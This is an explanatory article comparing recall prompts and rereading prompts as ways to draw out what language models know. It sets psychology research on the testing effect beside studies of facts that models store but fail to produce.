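# Recall prompts and rereading prompts: which reveals more of what a language model can do at equal token cost?

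## Two ways to prompt a language model before it answers

A prompt is the text a person gives a language model, such as Claude, Gemini or GPT, to get an answer. The simplest prompt is just the question. Researchers have tried many additions to it. Two of the simplest ask the model to reread the question or to write down whatever seems relevant before it answers, as a student might in an exam. Both make the exchange longer, so they use more tokens.

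Take the question "What is the name of the 10th King of Nepal?" Someone could put it to a model in three forms:

- What is the name of the 10th King of Nepal?
- What is the name of the 10th King of Nepal? Read the question again: What is the name of the 10th King of Nepal?
- What is the name of the 10th King of Nepal? Before you answer, write down the facts you know that bear on this.

A *rereading prompt* presents the question, or other supplied material, again before the model answers, without asking for anything new. *Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Xu, Tao and colleagues, 2023) puts the words "Read the question again" between the two copies. A *recall prompt* makes the model write down relevant knowledge of its own before it answers.

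The Nepal question comes from *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models retrieve facts they have stored. The researchers put it to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that can reason in writing before answering, and whose users can switch that reasoning off. With reasoning off, the model incorrectly answered "Jitari Malla". With it on, the model listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. The researchers then took the facts from that list, deleted the one that gave the answer away, and supplied the rest as context with reasoning off. The model answered Birendra again. When they instead supplied an empty sentence, repeated to match the length of the facts, the model named the seventh king.

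The names of the first nine kings therefore had an effect that extra length alone did not. But this is one question, which Gekhman and colleagues picked as an illustration, and it does not test the three forms above. They gave the facts back to the model, whereas a recall prompt would have asked the model for them, and they did not try repeating the question.

### What the model has to work with

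A language model reads and writes *tokens*, units of text that are a word or part of one. It produces an answer in a loop. From all the tokens so far it computes a probability for every token that could come next, the software selects one, that token joins the text, and the loop runs again until the answer is complete. If x is the question and y is an answer made of the tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, then

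p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Every factor depends only on text further to the left.

In this notation, a model asked a direct question draws its answer from p(y | x). With a rereading prompt, it draws the answer from p(y | x, x), ignoring the few words between the copies. With a recall prompt, it first generates some text z from p(z | x), where x now includes the instruction to write down facts, and then draws the answer from p(y | x, z). The prompt writer knows in advance what text a rereading prompt adds, but no one knows z until the model generates it. This text can contain information that the question didn't mention, such as the names of nine other kings, and it can be false or vary between runs.

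Token order also limits the computation inside most current language models. An operation called attention lets the computation at one token draw on other tokens, but in these models it can draw only on earlier ones. This is called *causal attention*. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) explains that "past tokens cannot attend to future tokens". In the question about Nepal, the computation at "10th" can't use "Nepal", because "Nepal" comes later. If the question is repeated, the "10th" in the second copy can draw on the "Nepal" in the first. Xu and colleagues examined LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta, and found that tokens in the second copy did attend to words that come later in the question. This shows that the second copy can draw on those words, but attention maps alone can't show that doing so improves any answers.

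Rereading probably helps little with a ten-word question, because the model can already draw on the whole question when it starts to answer. It is more likely to help with a long prompt that has its point at the end. Leviathan and colleagues built a task in which a list of fifty names is followed by a request for the 25th. The model first reads the names with no indication that position matters, but on the second pass the request is already in the text before them. The same reasoning applies to a multiple-choice item that gives the options before the question.

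A model's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, help determine what it computes from a given text. Answering a question doesn't change the weights. When the model lists kings, it only adds text that it can draw on, so the benefit is lost if someone deletes the list or starts a new conversation.

A model can draw on knowledge stored in its weights, which researchers call *parametric knowledge*, or on information in the prompt. It needs its weights to name the tenth King of Nepal, since the question lists no kings, but it can find the 25th name on a list in the prompt by reading it there. A recall prompt has the model write out what it knows from its weights, so that later tokens can attend to it. A rereading prompt gives the model a second pass over text it already has. Most guesses about the two prompts' strengths follow from this difference, but they still need experimental support.

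A language model may need to write down neighbouring facts before it can give one that it "knows". *Recitation-Augmented Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2022) explains this with the example of a student in a closed-book exam who has to give the tenth decimal of π. Few textbooks state that the tenth decimal is 5, but many print 3.14159 26535, and a student who has memorised that line can write it out and count. A model may likewise have learned a fact as part of a sequence or passage, and then be asked for it in a form that the training text never used. Lists of monarchs look like another case, which would fit what happened with Nepal.

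Sun and colleagues turned the idea into an early recall prompt. They showed the model a few questions, each with a passage containing the evidence for its answer, so that it would write its own passage for a new question. Then they put that passage into the prompt and had the model answer the question.

Psychologists use "retrieval" to mean getting something out of one's own memory, as do Gekhman and colleagues when they write of "generative self-retrieval". In software, the word usually means that a program searches a collection of documents and pastes what it finds into the prompt, which Sun and colleagues compare to an open-book exam. A recall prompt is closer to a closed-book exam, because the model receives no outside documents and everything it writes comes from its weights and the question.

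### Models that write before answering, unasked

A *reasoning trace* is the text a model generates between the question and its final answer. A few years ago, users had to ask for one, typically with a phrase like "think step by step". Developers have since trained models to produce traces without being asked, and users can no longer turn this off in several recent models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* states that thinking, its term for this, is always on in both models, and that a request to disable it returns an error. In Anthropic's tests, a line such as "answer directly without deliberating" did not stop Fable 5.2 from thinking, except at the lowest effort setting. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol has no "none" setting for reasoning effort, and Google Cloud users cannot turn thinking off in the older Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

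Even when thinking is "always on", Claude doesn't necessarily produce a trace every time. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, it judges for each request whether reasoning would improve the answer, and it might answer a simple factual question directly, without a trace. The question about the tenth King of Nepal looks simple, but it is the sort of question on which a trace made the difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

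Reasoning models complicate the comparison between prompts because they may reread the question or recall facts without being asked. Gekhman and colleagues read through traces on factual questions and found few step-by-step derivations. The traces tended to list candidate answers, recall relevant facts or describe a plan for searching. Leviathan and colleagues observe that models trained to reason often begin by repeating parts of the user's request. A single trace can thus contain both rereading and recall, so an experimenter who prompts for either may only be duplicating what the model already does.

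A clean test needs a model that answers immediately when told to. Gekhman and colleagues therefore used models whose reasoning could be switched off. Leviathan and colleagues ran their main tests in early 2025 on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which they asked not to reason. Such results measure the effects of the two prompts in isolation, but not how much of either effect remains when a model is free to reason before answering.

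### Where the idea comes from

People who read a text and then recall it from memory remember more of it days later than people who spend the same time rereading it. Psychologists call this the testing effect. Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in *Test-Enhanced Learning*, found it in students on tests two days and one week after practice, but the students who had reread did better on a test after five minutes.

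Sun and colleagues designed the recall prompt to mimic the way people recite relevant facts. They cite a 2009 study by McDaniel and colleagues, *The Read-Recite-Review Study Strategy*, in which students who read a factual passage, recited it and then reviewed it recalled more than students who reread it. For the rereading prompt, Xu and colleagues point to research on how people reread questions to understand them better. Psychologists had been comparing recall with rereading for decades, and their results favour recall in the long run, so it is easy to see why someone would expect the same of prompts.

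The comparison with students calls for caution because recalling a passage changes what a student will remember next week, while a recall prompt doesn't change a model's weights. If the prompt helps, it must do so through the text it adds within the same exchange.

### What a score leaves out

This matters most to evaluators, who try to establish what a model can do, sometimes to decide whether it is safe to release. A test score measures what the model did under one prompt. If a different prompt would have brought out more, the score understates the model's ability, and the evaluator cannot tell this from the score alone. Getting a model to show an ability it already has, whether through prompting, sampling many answers or light training, is called *elicitation*. Sun and colleagues concluded from their experiments that better prompts draw a large and underestimated amount of knowledge out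 of a model's weights.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, measured how much wording alone affects whether a model answers correctly. They had a model rewrite the questions of six standard tests in several equivalent ways, checked that the meaning was unchanged, and gave every version to around twenty models per test, answering without built-in reasoning. Whether the typical model answered correctly depended on the wording for 37% of questions on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and for 55% on TruthfulQA, which asks about popular misconceptions. The ordinary score lies between the share of questions a model gets right in every wording and the share it gets right in at least one, so it understates what the model can be brought to do and overstates how reliably it gives the right answer.

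The figure for SimpleQA, a test of hard, short factual questions, was only 6%. The models failed most of those questions in every wording. The question about the tenth King of Nepal is roughly of this type, and rephrasing seems to help little with such questions. That makes it more interesting that Gemini 2.5 Flash named the king once it had the other nine in its context.

Whether recall prompts or rereading prompts reveal more for the same number of tokens depends on three smaller questions. One is which abilities should count as *latent*, meaning that a model shows them under some conditions but not under the ordinary prompt. Faghih and colleagues count a question as latent if the model answers it in at least one equivalent wording. Adding a list of nine kings changes more than the wording, and a sceptic could say that it makes the question easier, even if the model wrote the list itself.

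Another question is what counts as an equal budget. Repeating the question about Nepal adds about a dozen tokens for the model to read, while listing kings adds many more for it to write. Anthropic charges five times as much for a token Fable 5.2 writes as for one it reads.

Judging by how the two prompts work, recall probably helps more with naming the tenth king, and rereading with finding the 25th name in a list of fifty. No published experiment seems to have compared both prompts on the same questions with matched token counts, so for now the evidence comes from studies that tested one or the other.

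## Experiments on people: recalling a text against rereading it

Roediger and Karpicke ran two experiments with students at Washington University in St. Louis. Both used passages of a little over 250 words each, one about the sun and one about sea otters. The researchers divided each passage into 30 ideas and counted how many of them a student could write down afterwards, in any wording and any order.

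In the first experiment, 120 students read both passages for seven minutes each. They then spent seven minutes rereading one passage and seven minutes writing down what they could remember of the other. Nobody told them what they had missed. Some took the final test five minutes later, others after two days or a week. After five minutes, they remembered more of the passage they had reread (81%) than of the one they had practised recalling (75%), but they remembered more of the recalled passage after two days (68% against 54%) and after a week (56% against 42%).

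In the second, more famous experiment, another 180 students worked on a single passage for four periods in a row. One group read it in all four periods, another read it in the first three and recalled it in the last, and the third read it in the first and recalled it in the other three. Again, the students received no feedback.

| Schedule | Times read, on average | Minutes of practice | Remembered after 5 minutes | Remembered after a week |
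| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four study periods | 14.2 | 20 | 83% | 40% |
| Three study periods, one recall | 10.3 | 25 | 78% | 56% |
| One study period, three recalls | 3.4 | 35 | 71% | 61% |

The ranking after a week is the reverse of the ranking after five minutes. Scores were 52% lower after a week than after five minutes for students who only read, and 14% lower for those who recalled three times. Most of the benefit came with the first recall. Replacing one study period with a recall raised the one-week score by 16 points. Replacing two more added only five points, a difference too small to be statistically reliable with 30 students in each group.

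The students did not predict this result. Before they left, they rated from 1 to 7 how well they would remember the passage in a week. The group that had only read gave the highest rating, 4.8, and the group that had recalled three times gave the lowest, 4.0.

### Equal time, unequal exposure

According to the original paper, study periods in the second experiment lasted five minutes and each recall test lasted ten, so the students who recalled three times practised for 35 minutes and the rereaders for 20. Later accounts tend to describe the practice time as equal. *Retrieval-based learning* (Karpicke, 2025), a review of the field, describes it this way, and *Resurgence of Interest in the Testing Effect* (Roediger and Karpicke, 2018) gives the recall periods as five minutes long. The reversal also appears in the first experiment, where every period lasted seven minutes, so it doesn't depend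 on the extra practice time. The equal-time result is the first experiment's 56% against 42%, rather than the much-quoted 61% against 40% from the second.

Even with equal time, rereaders revisit every idea in the text, while students who recall it without feedback revisit only the ideas they remember, which was about 70% of them in these experiments. Roediger and Karpicke wrote in 2018 that this puts recall at a disadvantage. That makes recall's better result after one week more impressive. It also makes rereading's better result after five minutes harder to interpret, because rereading may have done better only by covering the other 30%.

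In 2011, Kornell and colleagues proposed an explanation for the reversal, which they called the bifurcation account. They assumed that rereading strengthens every idea a little, that recalling strengthens the retrieved ideas a lot and the others not at all, and that all ideas then fade at the same rate. Suppose a passage has ten ideas, and a student can produce an idea on the final test if its strength is at least 1. Rereading adds 3 units to all ten. Recall adds 6 units to the seven ideas the student retrieves and leaves the other three at zero. If every idea loses 1 unit in five minutes, the rereader can produce ten ideas and the recaller seven. If every idea loses 4 units in a week, the rereader can produce none and the recaller still seven. Real memories vary in strength, so real scores decline more gradually, but the order can reverse in the same way.

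On this account, rereading should lose its early lead if students retrieve nearly everything during practice, because a short delay does not in itself favour rereading. Karpicke argues for this interpretation and cites several experiments in which recall practice beat rereading even when the final test came at the end of the same session. This matters for prompts because the answer follows them immediately.

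Psychologists had found the same crossover with word lists before 2006, but it was small. In 1978, Thompson and colleagues reported that repeated testing led by three percentage points after 48 hours, which was not statistically significant. In 2003, Wheeler and colleagues found a lead of about five points after a week. Roediger and Karpicke suspected that the effect was small because people had recalled too few of the words during practice. They chose prose partly because people can recall more of it.

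### What the pooled experiments show

A meta-analysis pools many experiments by converting each result to a common scale. The scale here is Hedges' g, which is the average final score after recall practice minus the average after the comparison activity, with the difference divided by the standard deviation of the scores and slightly corrected for small samples. A positive g means the average score was higher after recall practice.

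*The Effect of Testing Versus Restudy on Retention* (Rowland, 2014) pooled 159 comparisons from laboratory experiments, including only those that gave restudy as much time as the test. Recall practice did better by an average of g = 0.50 (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.58). It came out ahead in 81% of the comparisons, and restudy did in 18%. A 2023 review by Shanks, Don and colleagues, also titled *Test-Enhanced Learning*, equates the average effect to moving a student from the 50th percentile to the 69th.

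*Rethinking the Use of Tests* (Adesope, Trevisan and Sundararajan, 2017) covered a wider range of studies. It pooled 272 effects from 118 articles, including classroom studies and studies whose control group did something unrelated or nothing.

| Comparison | Rowland | Adesope and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recall against restudy | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Recall against an unrelated task or no activity | not included | 0.93 |
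| With feedback on the practice test | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Without feedback | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| Final test within a day | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Final test later | 0.69 | 0.82 (1 to 6 days), 0.69 (7 to 42 days) |

The measured benefit of recall is nearly twice as large when the control group does nothing as when it rereads. Adesope and colleagues found a similar gap for time, with an average benefit of 0.50 in studies that gave both groups equal time and 1.00 in studies that did not. Extra time alone may not explain this gap, because many of the studies with unequal time probably had control groups that did nothing. Still, those studies alone would greatly overstate what recall does in a fixed amount of time.

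Rowland found that feedback made a large difference, while Adesope and colleagues found that it made almost none. Their mix of control groups may partly explain the disagreement. Feedback makes up for the ideas a student failed to recall, which matters more when the control group rereads everything than when it sees nothing again.

Rowland's breakdown of results by how much students recalled during practice is the best evidence on the exposure problem. Without feedback, the advantage of recall over restudy was g = 0.03 when students recalled half of the material or less, 0.29 when they recalled between 51% and 75%, and 0.56 when they recalled more. So recall practice without feedback beats rereading only if students recall more than half of the material.

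The famous reversal doesn't appear in Rowland's averages for experiments in which students either got feedback or recalled more than 75% during practice. Recall was ahead by 0.58 when the final test came within a day and by 0.78 when it came later. A longer delay seems to enlarge recall's advantage but isn't necessary for it.

These averages may overstate the benefit of recall. In Rowland's data, published experiments averaged an effect of 0.58 and unpublished ones 0.25, which suggests that experiments finding small effects are less likely to be published. The gap nearly disappeared among experiments with feedback or high recall, so part of it comes from weaker designs in the unpublished work. The materials were also narrow, since 129 of the 159 comparisons used single words or word pairs and only 23 used prose.

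Newer reviews include studies done outside the laboratory. *Testing (Quizzing) Boosts Classroom Learning* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2021) pooled 222 studies with 48,478 students and again found an average effect of 0.50. For mathematics, *A Meta-analytic Review of the Effectiveness of Spacing and Retrieval Practice* (Murray, Horner and Göbel, 2025) found only seven studies that compared testing with restudy. Their average effect was lower, at 0.18, with a confidence interval that included zero. The newest review, *Testing frequency and student achievement* (Dietrichson, Seerup and colleagues, 2026), reports consistently positive estimates that were not always statistically significant. In exploratory analyses, practice tests seemed to help less with complex material, and less when the alternative was itself an active way of learning.

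Some recent experiments have also failed to find the effect. In two experiments reported in *Testing the testing effect on prolific* (Sigayret, Parmentier and Silvestre, 2026), recall practice did not improve learning among paid participants recruited through the website Prolific. In one experiment in *The Testing Effect for Visual Materials Depends on Preexisting Knowledge* (2023), restudying images of meaningless squiggles led to better scores on a delayed test than recalling them did.

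### Direct and indirect effects

In a companion review to their 2006 experiments, Roediger and Karpicke distinguished two ways recall can help. It can directly change the memory, or it can have an indirect or "mediated" effect by making some other activity work better. For example, a student who takes a practice test learns which parts of the chapter they know poorly and spends the evening on those.

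To isolate the direct effect, an experimenter has to withhold feedback and any further study after the recall. The 2006 experiments did this, as did Hanawalt in 1937, who had people study line drawings and redraw them from memory. People who redrew them only once, at some point in the following two months, showed the usual forgetting, while those who redrew them repeatedly over the same period forgot little or nothing. Karpicke calls this a remarkable example of the direct effect, but points out that no group simply looked at the drawings again, so repeated viewing might have worked as well.

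Feedback solves the exposure problem but introduces the indirect effect, because a student may study the correct answer more attentively after a failed attempt. Rowland's figure of 0.73 for experiments with feedback therefore combines the direct and indirect effects without separating them.

Some experiments show the indirect effect almost on its own. People who recall a list several times in a row without feedback hardly improve from one attempt to the next. But when they then study the list again, they gain more from it than people who had recalled the list only once. Even a wrong guess can help. People asked to guess the partner of "tide" before seeing the pair "tide – beach" will very likely guess wrong, yet they remember the pair better than people who only studied it.

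Shanks and colleagues describe a study in which Szpunar and colleagues (2013) showed undergraduates a statistics lecture in four parts. After each of the first three parts, one group answered questions on it and the other restudied its key concepts. Both groups then watched the fourth part and took a test on it. The group that had answered questions scored 89%, and the group that had restudied scored 65%. Recalling the earlier parts could not have strengthened the students' memory of the fourth, which they hadn't yet seen, so it must have changed how they learned it.

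The two effects can work together. In *Repeated retrieval during learning is the key to long-term retention*, Karpicke and Roediger (2007) had people learn word lists and tested them a week later. Repeated testing beat repeated studying, as usual, but people who alternated between studying and testing remembered the most.

### Four explanations

Psychologists agree much more about the effect than about its cause. Karpicke sets out four theories and is blunt about the weaknesses of all but the one he helped develop.

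*Transfer-appropriate processing* is the idea that practice helps most when it uses the same mental operations as the final test. Taken strictly, it predicts that practice works best when the practice test and the final test have the same format. The evidence for this is poor. Rowland found an average effect of 0.46 when the formats matched and 0.58 when they differed, which is the opposite of the prediction, though the difference was not statistically reliable. Adesope and colleagues found a modest advantage for matching formats, 0.63 against 0.53. But in several experiments, practicing recall helped more than practicing recognition (picking out studied items from a list), even when the final test was a recognition test. Karpicke keeps the theory as a rule of thumb and looks elsewhere for a mechanism.

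According to the theory of *strength and retrieval effort*, recalling something with difficulty strengthens the memory more than recalling it easily. Bjork and Bjork made this more exact in 1992 by distinguishing a memory's storage strength, which is how firmly someone has learned it, from its retrieval strength, which is how easily it comes to mind at the moment. In their account, retrieving a memory adds more to its storage strength when its retrieval strength is low. The theory predicts that harder practice tests help students more, provided they get the answer in the end.

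Rowland's data support this fairly well. Among experiments with feedback or high initial recall, the effect was 0.36 for recognition practice, 0.72 for recall with a cue and 0.81 for recall from a blank page. With feedback, the effect was largest (0.99) when students got half or less right on the first attempt, and smallest (0.40) when they got more than 75% right. Without feedback, difficulty reduces the benefit, since students gain nothing from an idea they never recall. Karpicke objects that the theory explains little, because saying that recalled items become stronger mostly repeats that people remember them better.

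In 2009, Carpenter proposed a mechanism called *elaborative retrieval*. While someone searches for an answer, related words come to mind and are stored in memory with the answer, which gives the person more ways to recall it later. Carpenter had people learn word pairs and then either restudy them or recall the second word from the first. "Toast" brings "bread" to mind at once, but someone who sees "basket" may think of eggs and fruit before reaching "bread". The theory predicts that recall has a larger benefit for weakly linked pairs, and Carpenter's results matched this prediction.

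Other tests have gone against the theory that recall works by activating related words. If it does, those words should be more active after recall than after study, but Lehman and Karpicke often found the opposite in 2016. A later experiment by Hausman and Rhodes found some activation, but so little that the researchers doubted it could explain the effect. Producing related words on purpose should work as well as recall, but it hasn't. It is also unclear what words would come to mind for Hanawalt's abstract drawings. Rowland found nearly identical effects for word pairs with related meanings (0.66) and unrelated ones (0.67), although comparisons across different experiments are a weak test. Psychologists have some doubts about this theory, which is the one that most resembles a model listing nine kings to reach the tenth.

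Karpicke and colleagues proposed the *episodic context* account in 2014. It assumes that people store a fact together with the circumstances in which they came across it, such as the time, the place and what came before. To retrieve the fact, they try to return mentally to those circumstances. If they succeed, the stored memory then carries traces of both the original occasion and the present one, which gives them more clues to search with on a later test.

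If this account is right, recall should help more than recognition, because someone can often recognise a word without thinking back to when they learned it. Recall attempts spread over time should also help more than attempts in quick succession, because the circumstances change more in between. Both predictions match the evidence, but neither is unique to this theory, since effort would explain them too. Karpicke naturally favours this account, but Rowland also concluded that theories of the testing effect would benefit from considering context and that the evidence for elaboration was limited.

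### New questions, and questions students write themselves

In most of these experiments, the final test covers the same material as the practice. Fewer measure *transfer*, performance on questions that differ from the practised ones. Adesope and colleagues found an average effect of 0.53 for transfer, not reliably different from the 0.63 for plain retention, but the transfer average comes from only 11 effects, compared with 243 for retention. *The Use of Retrieval Practice in the Health Professions* (2025) gives a pooled figure of 0.40 for transfer.

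One well-known experiment suggests that students can draw inferences from recalled material as well as repeat it. Karpicke and Blunt (2011) had one group read a science text, recall it, and then repeat both steps. Another group spent the same total time reading the text and drawing a diagram of its concepts. Shanks and colleagues report that the recall group did better a week later, both on questions about what the text stated and on questions that required inferences from it.

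Recall practice seems to help much less with material it didn't cover. This is a problem when students have to choose what to practise, as they usually do, and as a model does when it gets a recall prompt. Myers, Hausman and Rhodes (2023) studied students in this situation in *Testing Effects for Self-Generated Versus Experimenter-Provided Questions*. They expected students to benefit both from writing questions and from answering them later.

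In the two experiments that included rereading, with 202 and 268 students, everyone first read a passage about monetary policy or ice ages for five minutes. One group then spent seven minutes writing questions about it while the other two groups reread it. Everyone repeated these steps with the other passage, so about twelve minutes passed between writing the first questions and answering them. For the first passage, the question writers then spent seven minutes answering their own questions from memory, the second group answered eight questions from the researchers, and the third group read the content of those eight questions as statements. Everyone then had the passage for five more minutes, which the first two groups used to mark their answers. All three groups went through the same steps for the second passage. They took the final test about fifteen minutes later in one experiment and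 two days later in the other.

Students who wrote their own questions did worse than the rereaders on factual questions in both experiments, by about half a standard deviation at the short delay and a third at the long one. The groups did not reliably differ on questions that required them to connect several parts of the passage. Students given the researchers' questions did not reliably outscore the rereaders on the whole test. After two days, however, they scored higher on the final questions that covered the same material as the practice, with 83% against the rereaders' 75%.

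This is probably partly because the students' own questions covered less of the final test. Only 26% of their questions in the first of these experiments, and 36% in the second, concerned anything on the test, compared with half of the researchers' questions. In the first experiment, all three groups together answered 86% of final questions correctly when their practice had covered the material, and 60% when it had not. The students may also have written easier questions, since they answered about 80% of their own correctly, while the other group answered about 70% of the ones it was given.

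Several earlier studies had found that writing one's own questions was as good as answering someone else's, or better than rereading. Myers and colleagues think time may account for the difference. In some of those studies, students had no time limit, and those who wrote questions spent at least twice as long as those who reread. The advantage disappeared when time was equal.

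## How much a model stores but fails to produce

A recall prompt can help only with facts that the model learned in training but doesn't give when asked directly. Students who recalled half the material or less gained almost nothing from recall practice without feedback, and a recall prompt presumably has a similar limit. If models get questions wrong mainly because they never learned the answers, asking them to write down what they know won't help much.

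*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with the question of which band gave its first concert at a club called the Boardwalk. The correct answer is Oasis. A model that names another band may never have learned where Oasis first played, in which case the knowledge is absent and only further training would supply it. Or the model may have learned the fact but fail to produce it in reply to this question. The knowledge is then latent, and a different prompt might bring it out.

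Correct answers can also be ambiguous about whether the model stored the fact. A model that never learned it could write that Oasis formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played, then infer the answer. A prompt that encourages such reasoning raises the score without revealing a stored fact.

An ordinary test score doesn't show whether a model lacks a capability or has it but fails to produce it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that performance can start out identical in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers either test the model under more helpful conditions or examine the computation inside it.

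### Asking for a fact in its original setting

Calderon and colleagues tried more helpful conditions. They took facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, on the assumption that developers train most models on Wikipedia. Gemini 2.5 Pro selected the facts and wrote the questions, and searches on Google helped to weed out questions with more than one right answer. After manual checks, 2,150 facts remained, with ten tasks for each. One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money. Its ten tasks were:

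- two that supply the Wikipedia passage up to the point where Paterson's name appears, one asking the model to continue the text and the other ending in a question
- two "direct" questions, in different wordings, that ask for the bassist without supplying the passage
- two "reverse" questions that ask for the band instead
- multiple-choice versions of the four direct and reverse questions.

The researchers gave every task to 13 models, eight times with thinking and eight times without, which produced about 4.5 million answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, itself one of the 13, graded them, and GPT-5 gave the same grade to 98% of a sample. For a question q with c correct and i incorrect answers, the grade is

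g(q) = c / (c + i).

Answers that are too vague to judge don't count. If a model gives three correct answers, one incorrect answer and four vague ones, its grade is 0.75.

A model *encodes* a fact if its grade is above 0.5 on at least one of the two tasks that supply the passage, with thinking off. It *knows* the fact if its grade is above 0.5 on all four direct and reverse questions. The table gives the percentage of facts in each resulting category for five of the models.

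| Model | Encoded, known without thinking | Encoded, known only with thinking | Encoded, not known | Not encoded, known with thinking | Not encoded, not known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.0 | 19.2 | 26.9 | 0.5 | 8.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 0.5 | 23.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 85.2 |

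The strongest models in the study encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, they encoded but could not recall 26% to 34% of all facts, and with thinking they still could not recall 11% to 12%. Most of these models' errors were failures of recall. The small Gemma 3 1B, by contrast, had not encoded most of the facts. From the 1-billion-parameter to the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, the share of facts neither encoded nor recalled fell from 85% to 23%, while the share encoded but not recalled rose from 13% to 32%.

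In the Gemini and GPT-5 models, which their developers trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall without thinking. It recovered at most about 20% of the facts that the same models had not stored. Calderon and colleagues therefore conclude that thinking mainly helps a model reach facts it has stored.

The researchers had to ask GPT-4.1 and the Gemma models to reason step by step, which is closer to using a recall prompt. Judging by the published shares, this recovered about a third of the encoded but unknown facts for GPT-4.1 and about a fifth for Gemma 3 27B. The benefit may depend partly on training, and a prompt alone may achieve less. But these models also differ from the others in size and many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training.

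The two rules also make the gap between storage and recall look larger than it is. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each task, it would count as encoding 99% of facts, because that requires passing only one of two tasks, but as knowing only 66%, because that requires passing all four of the others, even though all the tasks were equally hard. Real results are not independent, but the strict rule for knowing must account for some of the gap. GPT-5 knew about 65% of the facts it encoded by the full rule. On direct questions alone, which ask for the same answer as the passage tasks, it passed both wordings for 83% of encoded facts. The remaining 17%, which it failed to give reliably when asked directly, is a better estimate of how much the missing passage matters.

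### Rare facts and reversed questions

Calderon and colleagues used Wikipedia page views to compare popular facts with rare ones. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. It directly recalled 85% of the popular facts it encoded and 63% of the rare ones. Some of this difference probably comes from the strict rule, which magnifies small differences in reliability. But thinking also raised recall of rare facts by 20 percentage points, compared with 11 for popular facts. Questions about obscure subjects therefore seem useful for finding latent knowledge.

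Models also had more trouble with reverse questions. A direct question asks for the name that comes later in the Wikipedia passage, and a reverse question asks for the earlier one. GPT-5 recalled 83% of encoded facts on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones. Thinking narrowed the gap to two points. Researchers call this weakness the *reversal curse*, and many have taken it to mean that models learn an association in only one direction.

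The multiple-choice results complicate that interpretation. Given four answers to choose from, nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. They could recognise answers that they often failed to produce. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have stored the association in both directions and only have trouble recalling it.

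Another possible explanation is that a multiple-choice question puts the right answer in the prompt, so the model can start from it. With "Love and Money" among the options, the model only has to work out who formed that band, and the passage gives the fact in that order. A model that had learned the association in only that direction could still answer correctly.

On either explanation, recognising an answer is easier than producing it, as it usually is for people. If a model lists several candidates before choosing one, and the right answer is among them, it then only has to recognise that answer. Gekhman and colleagues saw such lists in reasoning traces. A recall prompt might encourage them, but repeating the question adds no candidates.

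Calderon and colleagues compared formal and conversational versions of their questions in 104 statistical tests and found no significant effect of wording. This fits the earlier finding that rewording a hard factual question rarely helps a model answer it correctly.

### What the passage contributes

The test for encoding depends on text that the researchers supply, typically about a hundred words. The passage about the band Love and Money gives the place and year it formed, Glasgow in 1985, and names three of its four founders. This context helps the model much as the list of nine kings did for the question about Nepal. The encoding figures therefore also measure how often supplied context can enable the model to produce a fact without first being asked to recall something.

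A good passage might also let a model guess an answer it never learned. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by excluding facts that seemed easy to guess and by keeping thinking off. Given the same passages, Gemma 3 1B encoded only 14% of the facts, which suggests that the text seldom reveals the answer. But a large model can infer things from a passage that a small one can't, so some of the 95% to 98% may be inference.

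The researchers could choose the right passage only because they already knew the answer, which someone asking a real question doesn't. A recall prompt makes the model write the helpful text itself, and that text may be irrelevant or false. The share of encoded facts is therefore closer to an upper limit on how many facts a recall prompt could help the model produce than to a prediction of how many it will.

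### Looking for the answer inside the model

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the lead researcher of *Thinking to Recall*, looked for unexpressed knowledge in a model's internal states, the numbers it computes while processing text. The researchers put about 1,700 questions to three open models with seven to nine billion parameters. Each question asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, an artist's record label or a book's author. For each one, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct answer if the model had not produced it.

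They then scored every candidate answer by several methods. Some used only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of generating the answer or of replying "True" when asked whether it was correct. Another used a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on other questions to distinguish correct from incorrect answers using the model's internal states. The researchers measured knowledge as the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct answer scored higher.

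For example, Gemma 2 9B was asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The six candidate answers included two acceptable ones, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which made eight pairs of an acceptable and a wrong answer. The acceptable answer had the higher probability of being generated in three pairs and the higher probability of "True" in five. The probe ranked all eight pairs correctly. Yet the model gave "BMW" a 76% probability and never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples.

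Across the three models, the probe measured an average of 40% more knowledge than the best other method. The difference was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama, so the amount of hidden knowledge seems to vary a lot between models.

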